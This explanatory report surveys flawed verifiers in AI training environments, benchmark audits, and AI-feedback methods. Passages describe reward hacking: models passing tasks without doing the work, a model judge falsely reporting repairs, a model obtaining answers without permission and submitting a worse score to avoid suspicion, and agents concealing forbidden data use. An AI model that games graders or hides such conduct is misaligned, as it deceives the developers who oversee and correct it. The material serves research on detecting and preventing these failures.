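The damage from the false rewards depends on whether they follow a pattern. If every wrong attempt has the same 5% chance of passing, a right attempt still receives 20 times as much reward on average, and training should gradually favour right attempts. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in a simple model of training, training with a noisy verifier still produces the right behaviour as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

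Now suppose the 49 wrong attempts all use one shortcut that always passes. The shortcut gets the same reward as a real solution, so training makes both more common at the same rate. If nothing else changes their ratio, the model ends up using the shortcut 71% of the time and scoring 100%. A shortcut that is easier to repeat than a real solution could replace real solutions completely.

Experiments cited in the same paper support the distinction. In one, systematic false positives caused training to stall or collapse. In another, making half of the training verifiers too lenient cut the model's true capability by 7 points.

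A model can learn to exploit a flaw in a verifier without seeing the verifier's code or intending to cheat. Repeated reward is enough, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* points out. If a few attempts happen to exploit the flaw, training makes similar attempts more common.

### Flaws in benchmarks that people had checked

Developers rarely let outsiders inspect their training environments, so much of the evidence on defects comes from public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, one of the tests that Wei and colleagues used to measure gains from self-play, should have relatively few defects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and then keeping 500 of them.

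OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. Even if the other 362 problems are all sound, about 16% of the benchmark is seriously flawed.

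Most of these flaws caused the tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test required a function name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't include. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

If a model always fails a task whose tests check for a requirement missing from the description, training on that task teaches it nothing. If the model sometimes guesses the requirement, training rewards it for guessing what the tests check. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model used its memory of the software's release notes to work out a setting that the tests required but the task didn't mention.

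OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. By the time of the audit, frontier models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If those figures are right, the best model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes probably came from tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes through. Human reviewers chose such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

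Passing the tests also doesn't mean that a project would accept the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which changes were written by people and which by a model. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted the results for the reviewers' strictness. After the adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. This seems to be the result behind Reed's remark that maintainers would reject almost half of what automated graders accept.

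Maintainers rejected some of the changes for bugs or for breaking other code, but others only for poor style, so a rejected change wasn't necessarily wrong. The models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, also had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Style still matters for training, because a model that learns only from these tests gets no reward for writing code that people can maintain.

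The maintainers also checked 31 changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, but the difference probably comes from how the two teams chose their problems. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, and broken tests are a common reason for repeated failure. Noronha and colleagues saw the same pattern in machine-built office tasks, many of which looked hard only because they were broken.

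### Flaws in collections of agent tasks

Other audits have looked for wrong answers that pass. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a test of 1,860 command-line agent tasks. The researchers told three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to find a way to pass each task without doing the work, and didn't let them see the verifier's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A model judged which passing attempts were shortcuts, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand.

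*Veritas* (2026) tested official verifiers by running altered or deliberately wrong solutions through them. In one audit, a language model read about 43,000 lines of verifier code to find weak points, and a defect counted only if running a solution confirmed it.

| Benchmark | Confirmed defect | Tasks affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' Last Exam | Accepts a wrong solution or rejects a right one | 27 of 82 (33%) |
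| DeepSWE | Gives full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed | 36 of 106 (34%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Accepts a damaged result | 6 of 66 (9%) |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Accepts a damaged result | 3 of 70 (4%) |

These percentages are shares of tasks with at least one flaw. They can't be used directly as *f* in the formula above, because a task may have a flaw that a model would almost never hit by chance. The rows also come from different checks, so they don't show that Terminal-Bench is more reliable than DeepSWE. But a third of DeepSWE's hand-written verifiers missed an incomplete solution, so the human standard that machine-built environments have to match is far from perfect.

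*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* collects some worse cases. τ-bench, a customer-service test, counts an empty response as a success on some tasks. The verifiers released with MathConstruct, a mathematics benchmark, accepted all 127 invalid answers that researchers built to test them.

Some of this faulty work has already ended up in training sets. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) ran 873 recorded solutions from the collection used to train a 32B coding model. It found that 19.4% had passed their tests even though the code behaved differently from the real fix in a situation the task described. The model learned by imitating the solutions rather than through reinforcement learning, so it had no chance to search for more flaws, but it was still copying wrong answers marked as right.

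### Errors when a model is the verifier

Many tasks need a language model to score answers because no program can recognise every acceptable one. Suppose one of these verifiers accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of right ones, while a stricter one accepts 2% of wrong answers but rejects 40% of right ones.

The stricter verifier would usually be better for training, even though it rejects two in five correct answers. If half of a model's attempts are correct, 26% of the answers the lenient verifier rewards are wrong, compared with 3% for the strict one. If only 2% of attempts are correct, those figures rise to 95% and 62%, so neither verifier would be much use on very hard problems without another check.

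Models seem to be bad at judging the quality of tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a model judged whether new tests would block a known exploit. The researchers could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the tests on both the exploit and the correct solution, and 30 were wrong. The model reported that seven exploitable tasks had been repaired, but only one had.

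Machine-written verifiers can work well when what they check is precisely defined. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the researchers, with graduate training in the subject, reviewed 177 answers from the models being trained, including 101 that the programs had accepted and 76 that they had rejected. The researchers traced no mistake to a faulty program and found no reward hacking.

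This is good evidence that verifiers don't need human authors. But with no faulty acceptances in a sample of only 101, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A program can also test directly whether a mathematical object has certain properties, which it can't do for a research plan. The machine-written verifiers for Chae and colleagues' copied websites were much less reliable.

### What models learn from exploitable tasks

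A model trained on flawed tasks may learn unintended habits as well as shortcuts, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to appear in high-scoring attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple simulated learner. The reward depended only on the quality of the learner's actions, but a separate trait became more common when it accompanied good actions and less common when it accompanied poor ones. A trait that never appeared in any attempt couldn't spread.

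Suppose that in 10% of its attempts a model speculates about what the verifier checks, and that these attempts pass 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If each round of training reproduces attempts in proportion to their rewards, the share of attempts that include this speculation rises to 14% after one round and 87% after ten, even if no one rewards the speculation itself.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, tested whether something like this happens in a frontier model. They set out to measure reward-seeking, which is how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to see in ordinary training, because a model trying to please the grader and one trying to do the job behave identically whenever the grader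 rewards good work.

Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy was given invented documents describing company leaders who prefer honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. The other was given documents with those preferences swapped. Each copy then worked on coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

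| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | When it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also followed those preferences more, even on trivial choices such as which quotation marks to use, although the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and company leaders, training made comparatively little difference. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anything it read.

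Flawed tasks can strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference. Højmark and colleagues found that the average shift towards that preference was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to cheat on tests. They also cite experiments, including a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike the training tasks.

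Reward hacking may become harder to spot as models improve. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. A developer that checked only for implausibly high scores would have missed the cheating.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. The difference from o3 could be due to the amount of reinforcement learning, the model's ability or the kind of task, but outsiders can't examine o3's training to find out which.

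### Why variety could favour reward-seeking

Developers usually try to prevent narrow habits by training on more varied tasks. This should work against a trick that depends on one website or one set of tests, but it may strengthen the general habit of working out what the verifier will accept.

Suppose a developer can run 100,000 attempts. If it spreads them over ten environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts at learning each one's particular skills. If it spreads them over 1,000 environments, the model gets only 100 attempts at each. Either way, the model can practice a habit that helps everywhere in all 100,000 attempts.

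*Physics of RL* turns this argument into a simple mathematical model, in which

average reward = *pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*

Here *p* is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about getting reward, *S* is the average reward of those attempts, and *L* is the average reward when it relies on skills specific to the environment. If *S* starts out higher than *L* and reasoning about reward transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do, adding environments makes that reasoning more likely to prevail over the specific skills. The smaller *p* is at the start, the more environments this takes.

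Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. Such measurements could test qualitative arguments like the one about variety and help developers address the causes of misaligned traits.

Mass-produced environments could therefore cause problems whether their flaws are alike or different. If one generator makes the same mistake in thousands of verifiers, a model can exploit them all with a single trick. If the flaws differ, no single trick works everywhere, but a model can still benefit from checking each verifier for flaws. Better verifiers would help by reducing *S*, because a model gains less from reasoning about the grader when it can only score by doing the work. They wouldn't necessarily remove the habit of reasoning about the grader, since a model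 that aims to satisfy an accurate grader also gets full marks.

This matters for automated AI research because the trained model may build the next set of environments. If it has learned to satisfy graders, it might write verifiers that pass the developer's checks without testing whether they measure the right thing.

The argument has weak points. *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking gets more reward on average, and warns against taking its details too seriously. One reader commented that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, also transfers well between tasks. Varied training should also strengthen honest general skills, possibly more than it strengthens reward-seeking.

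Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as far from certain that models will come to pursue reward or similar goals. One possible defence is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the behaviour that the verifier happens to reward, so the model isn't learning to disobey. Højmark and colleagues say this can partly reduce the harm, but that unwanted habits can still spread.

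### Finding and repairing the flaws

Automated repair can remove many defects. Zhang and colleagues used it to raise the share of tasks that could be completed on their generated websites from about half to almost all. Other researchers use one model to attack a verifier and another to fix the flaws this exposes.

Repairs are more trustworthy when a computer can test them. A new test should reject the known exploit and accept a known correct solution. Running both checks would have exposed the six false repairs that the model judge reported. But the second check needs a correct solution, which may not exist for a task beyond human ability. Building a task backwards from its solution, as Noronha and colleagues did, avoids this problem for some kinds of work.

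Adding a second verifier helps if its mistakes are different. Take two verifiers that each accept 5% of wrong attempts and all right ones, on a task where 2% of attempts are right:

| Verifiers | Wrong attempts that pass | Wrong share of rewarded attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5% | 71% |
| Two, with half their mistakes in common | 2.5% | 55% |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 0.25% | 11% |

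Two copies of the same model used as verifiers would probably share many of their mistakes, so a test suite combined with a model that reads the code should do better. But each extra verifier also rejects some correct answers, which are already scarce on hard tasks.

Hiding the tests from the model is routine, but it isn't enough. The three models that passed 22% of the terminal tasks without solving them couldn't see the verifiers. It is more useful to keep some tests out of training. If the training score keeps rising while the score on the reserved tests doesn't, the model is probably exploiting something. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* uses a similar measure, the difference between the average reward and a stricter check of correctness. But the reserved tests have to be better than the training tests, or they will miss the same mistakes.

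Stronger models are also getting better at finding flaws. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. Both groups worked from the same automated shortlist of 286 tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how many broken tasks were left off the shortlist. OpenAI says such audits were costly or impractical at this scale until recently.

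The human part of that audit would be hard to extend to mass production. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If an automated filter flagged the same share of 100,000 machine-built tasks, the same procedure would take almost 200,000 reviews. In the production model, compute can't replace this expert time unless developers trust the agents to do the checking alone.

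None of these studies tests whether successive models improve faster at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The auditor has some advantages, because it can read the verifier, study a correct solution and run any test. But the learner needs only one flaw that the auditor missed. If a verifier has five flaws and an audit catches each independently with 90% probability, there is a 41% chance that at least one remains. Developers can keep auditing during training and inspect high-scoring attempts, which gives them another chance to catch a flaw before the model has learned much from it.

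Proof checkers such as Lean come closest to removing the problem, because a plausible but faulty argument earns no reward. However, the checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that this statement is the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version had "some" instead of "every", a model could prove it by showing that 4 = 2 + 2.

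Like false rewards, these translation mistakes make up a larger share of apparent successes when the problems are harder. Suppose 20 of 1,000 formal statements contain a mistake that makes them trivial, and a model can prove 2% of the other 980. It would prove all 20 faulty statements and about 20 of the intended ones. Every proof would be valid, but about half would prove the wrong statement, and someone would have to compare the statements with their originals to find out which.

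## Experiments that replace human judgement with AI feedback

Test suites and proof checkers can't score most of the work people want from language models. They can't determine which of two apologies is more sincere, or which summary leaves out the main point. Developers originally hired people to make such judgements. If models can make them, compute can replace human labour in another part of data production.

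### Learning a reward from human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these comparisons and trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that fits the choices people made:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

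If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A two-point lead raises that to 88%. The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model as the verifier. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. Without it, the model could find strange answers that score highly but that people dislike.

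In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 40 contractors to apply this method at OpenAI. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3B model to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so human labels are a noisy standard.

Even here, the reward model makes most of the judgements, because it scores far more answers than people ever compared. With AI feedback, a model also replaces the people who label the comparisons.

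### Constitutional AI and the first comparisons

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels with AI feedback, but only for training a model to be harmless. They wrote a short list of principles. The model answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its answers against a principle, and rewrote them. After training on the rewrites, it wrote two new answers to each request, and a model chose the one that better followed a principle picked at random. They then trained a reward model on those choices.

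The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. People still labelled about 43% of the comparisons and supplied the principles.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two kinds of feedback directly by training the same small Google model with each. Human raters then assessed the results:

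| Measure | Human feedback | AI feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries preferred to those of the model before RL | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the model before RL | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

A much larger model supplied the AI feedback, so part of this result is distillation. When a model of the same size as the learner gave the feedback, raters still preferred the trained model's summaries 68% of the time. A model can therefore learn from judgements by a model no stronger than itself, presumably because picking the better of two summaries is easier than writing a good one.

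Lee and colleagues estimate that a comparison costs $0.06 with GPT-4, at 2023 prices, and $0.67 with a human labeller. The AI price covers judging each pair twice, once with the answers in each order. For 100,000 comparisons, a developer would pay $6,000 instead of $67,000.

### Marking schemes and judges that reason

A choice between two answers doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected one, and a judge asked only which is better may choose the one that sounds better. Many developers now give the judge a marking scheme, or rubric. For HealthBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. An answer about sudden chest pain might gain ten points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose six for recommending an antacid. A model decides which criteria the answer meets and adds up the points.

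The doctors write each scheme once, and a model can then use it to score any number of attempts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) trained a 7B model this way. It scored up to 28% higher on a set of HealthBench questions than a model trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall mark. In this experiment a language model wrote the marking schemes, but they worked better when it had an expert's reference answer.

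The same approach can teach research planning. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues had a model extract research goals and marking schemes from published papers. They then trained a 30B model to write plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and approved 84% of the marking schemes. The judge was no stronger than the model being trained, but only the judge could see the marking schemes. Those schemes came from papers that people had written. The experts compared the plans without anyone carrying them out.

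*Idea2Plan* (2025) tests research planning with a marking scheme for each of 200 machine-learning papers. It also checks AI judges against expert annotations, because a judge can misapply even a good marking scheme.

Other judges reason before they give a score. In DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to write its own criteria for each question and criticise the answers against them. Sampling several judgements and combining them made the result more accurate. In the production model, more compute can therefore improve the quality of judgement as well as increase the quantity, at least on questions that the judge already handles fairly well.

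### Models that reward themselves

A model can also judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first used a few thousand human examples to train a 70B Llama model to answer questions and to mark answers out of five. They then had the model write and mark several answers to each new question, and trained it to favour the answers it had marked highest over those it had marked lowest.

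| Rounds of self-reward | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | Average answer length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 characters |
| 1 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 characters |
| 2 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 characters |

The model improved slightly as a judge even though the training data it generated contained only answers. But its answers more than doubled in length, and the win rates came from GPT-4, which tends to rate longer answers higher. Length may therefore account for some of the apparent gain in win rate.

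Padding probably doesn't explain all of the gain. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues had an 8B model judge its own judgements as well as its answers, and adjusted the training to limit the length of its answers. The model's length-corrected win rate on the test rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Both experiments ran for only a few rounds, so they don't show how far self-reward can go.

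### What judges get wrong

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured an AI judge's bias towards longer answers by asking one model for shorter or longer answers. Its win rate ranged from 23% to 64%. A statistical correction narrowed the range to 42–52%, so developers can remove much of this bias once they know about it.

Models also favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models trained to recognise their own writing came to prefer it more strongly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that much newer models still preferred their own output to better human work on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's research. This bias is a particular problem for bootstrapping, because a model that marks the better answer as worse trains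 its successor to avoid such answers.

A consistent bias in AI feedback does more damage than random mistakes, as it does with false rewards from a flawed verifier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained language models against one reward model while a larger one stood in for what people wanted. The score from the first model kept rising, but the score from the larger one rose and then fell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects something similar in OpenAI's latest flagship model, which he considers very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression and doesn't establish that AI feedback in training was the cause.

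Human labels can still help with comparisons that are difficult for models. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda, Wang and colleagues trained a program to decide which comparisons should go to people and which to a model. The mixture produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. The method works only if people can judge the difficult comparisons better than the model can, which may not be true when the subject is research.

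### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals out of five. Four of them read each proposal, first alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

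Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal appeared. This left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

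Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs, the highest score of the models tested. The lowest score was about 41%. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so the benchmark is too small to rank models reliably. It still shows a clear gap between the best model and the researchers. General ability doesn't seem enough to close that gap, since two of the strongest agents did about as well as guessing.

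Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its choice by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which, given its overall score, implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

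More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more effort in both versions of the test. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences had mixed effects. Some models used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which wouldn't help them judge a new idea.

The comparison between models (60%) and people (77%) is less fair than those figures suggest. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their choices and the models hadn't. One of the benchmark's authors agreed it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader pointed out that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that neither they nor the models had had enough time.

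Good labels are expensive to collect. The schedule Baig and colleagues describe adds up to about 90 researcher-hours of reading and discussion, or nearly an hour for each pair of proposals that survived the filtering. At the $150 an hour that another Anthropic project paid researchers, a label would cost almost $150, more than 200 times as much as the human comparison of summaries in 2023. For most pairs, the experts didn't agree well enough to provide a useful label.

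*IdeaTaste* (2026) evaluates models' research proposals without asking experts to choose between them. It gives models the literature up to 2025 and measures how closely their proposals match what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. This match is an imperfect measure of quality, since a proposal could be better than anything in the literature. But in a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success, and the proposals that no human paper resembled did worst.

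### Research with results to learn from

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that models can beat human experts when the models see the results of their experiments. The eight tasks include fine-tuning models and choosing pretraining data. The tested model chooses an experiment and describes it in words, and a fixed copy of Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code. The tested model then reads the results and chooses the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on one H100 chip. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task.

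The main measure is how much compute a model needs to match the best expert attempt. If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model gets a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each, while the experts' runs cost $9,123 each, including their pay.

Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on *TASTE* but roughly matched the best experts on the four *TasteVal* tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn report its score separately, so newer models don't explain the difference in results.

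| | *TASTE* | *TasteVal* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | Which of two proposals is better | Which experiment to run next |
| Results available before the final choice | None | A score after each successful experiment |
| Standard of success | Agreement with researchers | Measured performance |
| Claude Opus 5 | Near chance | 1.12 times as efficient as the best experts, on four tasks |

Experimental results can make up for poor judgement about which ideas will work. Suppose one in ten of a model's ideas works, compared with one in five of an expert's. The expert is twice as likely to succeed if each can try only one idea, but if each can try 20, the model has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works and the expert has a 99% chance. *TasteVal* also rewards learning from each result, because the model and the expert have the same amount of computing. A model that is bad at ranking ideas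 beforehand can do well by quickly noticing which ones are failing.

The models were less efficient when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation data in a variant of four tasks, so that the models had to build their own measures of progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. The experts had used the normal version, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people facing the same difficulty. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but a drop is what one would expect if the models had been using the score to correct their judgement.

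The models were also only moderately good at predicting experimental results. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from assuming the score wouldn't change and the smallest error possible given the noise in the experiments.

The models also won without inventing much. An AI labeller found no component that was new to the literature in 540 solutions sampled from their runs. Most of the better solutions combined published methods. The labeller found nothing new in the experts' solutions either, so this is no evidence that people are more original on these tasks. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months, much more slowly than their efficiency at matching the experts, which has doubled every 3 months since December 2025.

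A second experiment shows how much automated researchers can do with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and saw the scores.

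Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents hadn't seen.

The 28 human researchers had a serious disadvantage. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing the results, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each behaviour. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours of trial and error. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results, so people contributed to this work mainly by choosing what to measure.

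In a further test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design extra training for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored close to the released model on the ten behaviours. Published training pipelines use hundreds or thousands of times as many examples for alignment, though they cover far more than ten behaviours. This suggests that automated researchers can get good results from a small amount of data when they can measure its effects.

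### What could anchor a chain of AI judges

If a model's research goes beyond what people can assess, its judge may have to learn from an earlier AI judge. As with verifiers, adding judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time, as Fable 5 was on *TASTE*. A majority vote of 101 judges would be right about 98% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, and compute could then replace the experts, but the vote would be right only 60% of the time if they all made the same mistakes.

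*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to expect AI researchers to make the same mistakes. They share weights, training methods and data, and the people who supply their training data have biases in common. The paper argues that the resulting errors could convince a developer that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. It is about alignment research, but two copies of a model could just as easily share a mistaken belief about which training tasks are useful.

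One proposal is to anchor the AI judge to work whose results a computer can check. Moonshot's Kimi K2 judges its own answers to open-ended requests, and the company keeps updating the judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers. This depends on good judgement carrying over from those tasks to open-ended ones. In the discussion of *TASTE*, the benchmark's author considered this uncertain, and thought that today's models would be much stronger if training on one hard-to-check kind of research transferred easily to others. The gap between *TASTE* and *TasteVal* also suggests that transfer is limited so far.

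Developers could also study how a strong model learns from a weaker judge, using problems for which they know the answers but hide them during training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for better ways to do this. The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (score with weak labels − weak model's score) ÷ (score with true labels − weak model's score)

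If the weak model scores 60% and training on true labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a method that reaches 79.4% recovers 0.97 of the gap. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents achieved 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But they could measure their progress only because the true labels existed. A developer would have to hope that the same method worked on problems without true labels.

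People could continue to check the process instead of the conclusions. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* discusses evaluating both how automated researchers work and what they produce. It suggests using them on measurable problems to improve evaluation methods, including scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise work they couldn't assess alone. Chen and colleagues made each agent write a short paper describing its method before any results came in, and a separate model compared the paper with the code. Their monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to conceal the use of forbidden data.

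That kind of checking takes a lot of reading. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes automated projects that each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, written in dense jargon. People who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened. AI summaries would save time, but then the human check would depend on another AI judge.

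Many research judgements can eventually be checked against later results. *IdeaTaste* will compare models' proposals with each new year of publications, and a laboratory can compare its judges' predictions with the results of its largest training runs. These checks don't require a person with better judgement than the model, but they can take months. During a software intelligence explosion, a developer might have to train several new generations of judges before it found out whether the first had been right.

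## What the record of AI progress and the laboratories' measurements show

Most experiments on synthetic data used small models and only a few rounds of training. The record of AI progress covers the largest models over many years, but developers rarely disclose what produced each improvement.

### How much past progress came from data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that "a large fraction (but certainly not all)" of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. He can name few recent algorithmic changes that had a massive effect. The main ones are mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Both depend heavily on the data. In his view, other changes, such as a new method for adjusting a model's weights, mattered far less than better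 data. Millidge bases this on his experience in the field, not on measurements.

Epoch AI now considers the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer for a similar reason. Its researcher Anson Ho, whose team estimated that software efficiency in pretraining triples each year, has written that better data might account for most of that gain.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a direct attempt to separate the effect of better training recipes from the effect of better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, and averaged each model's scores on ten fairly easy tests. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to match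 the 2019 score.

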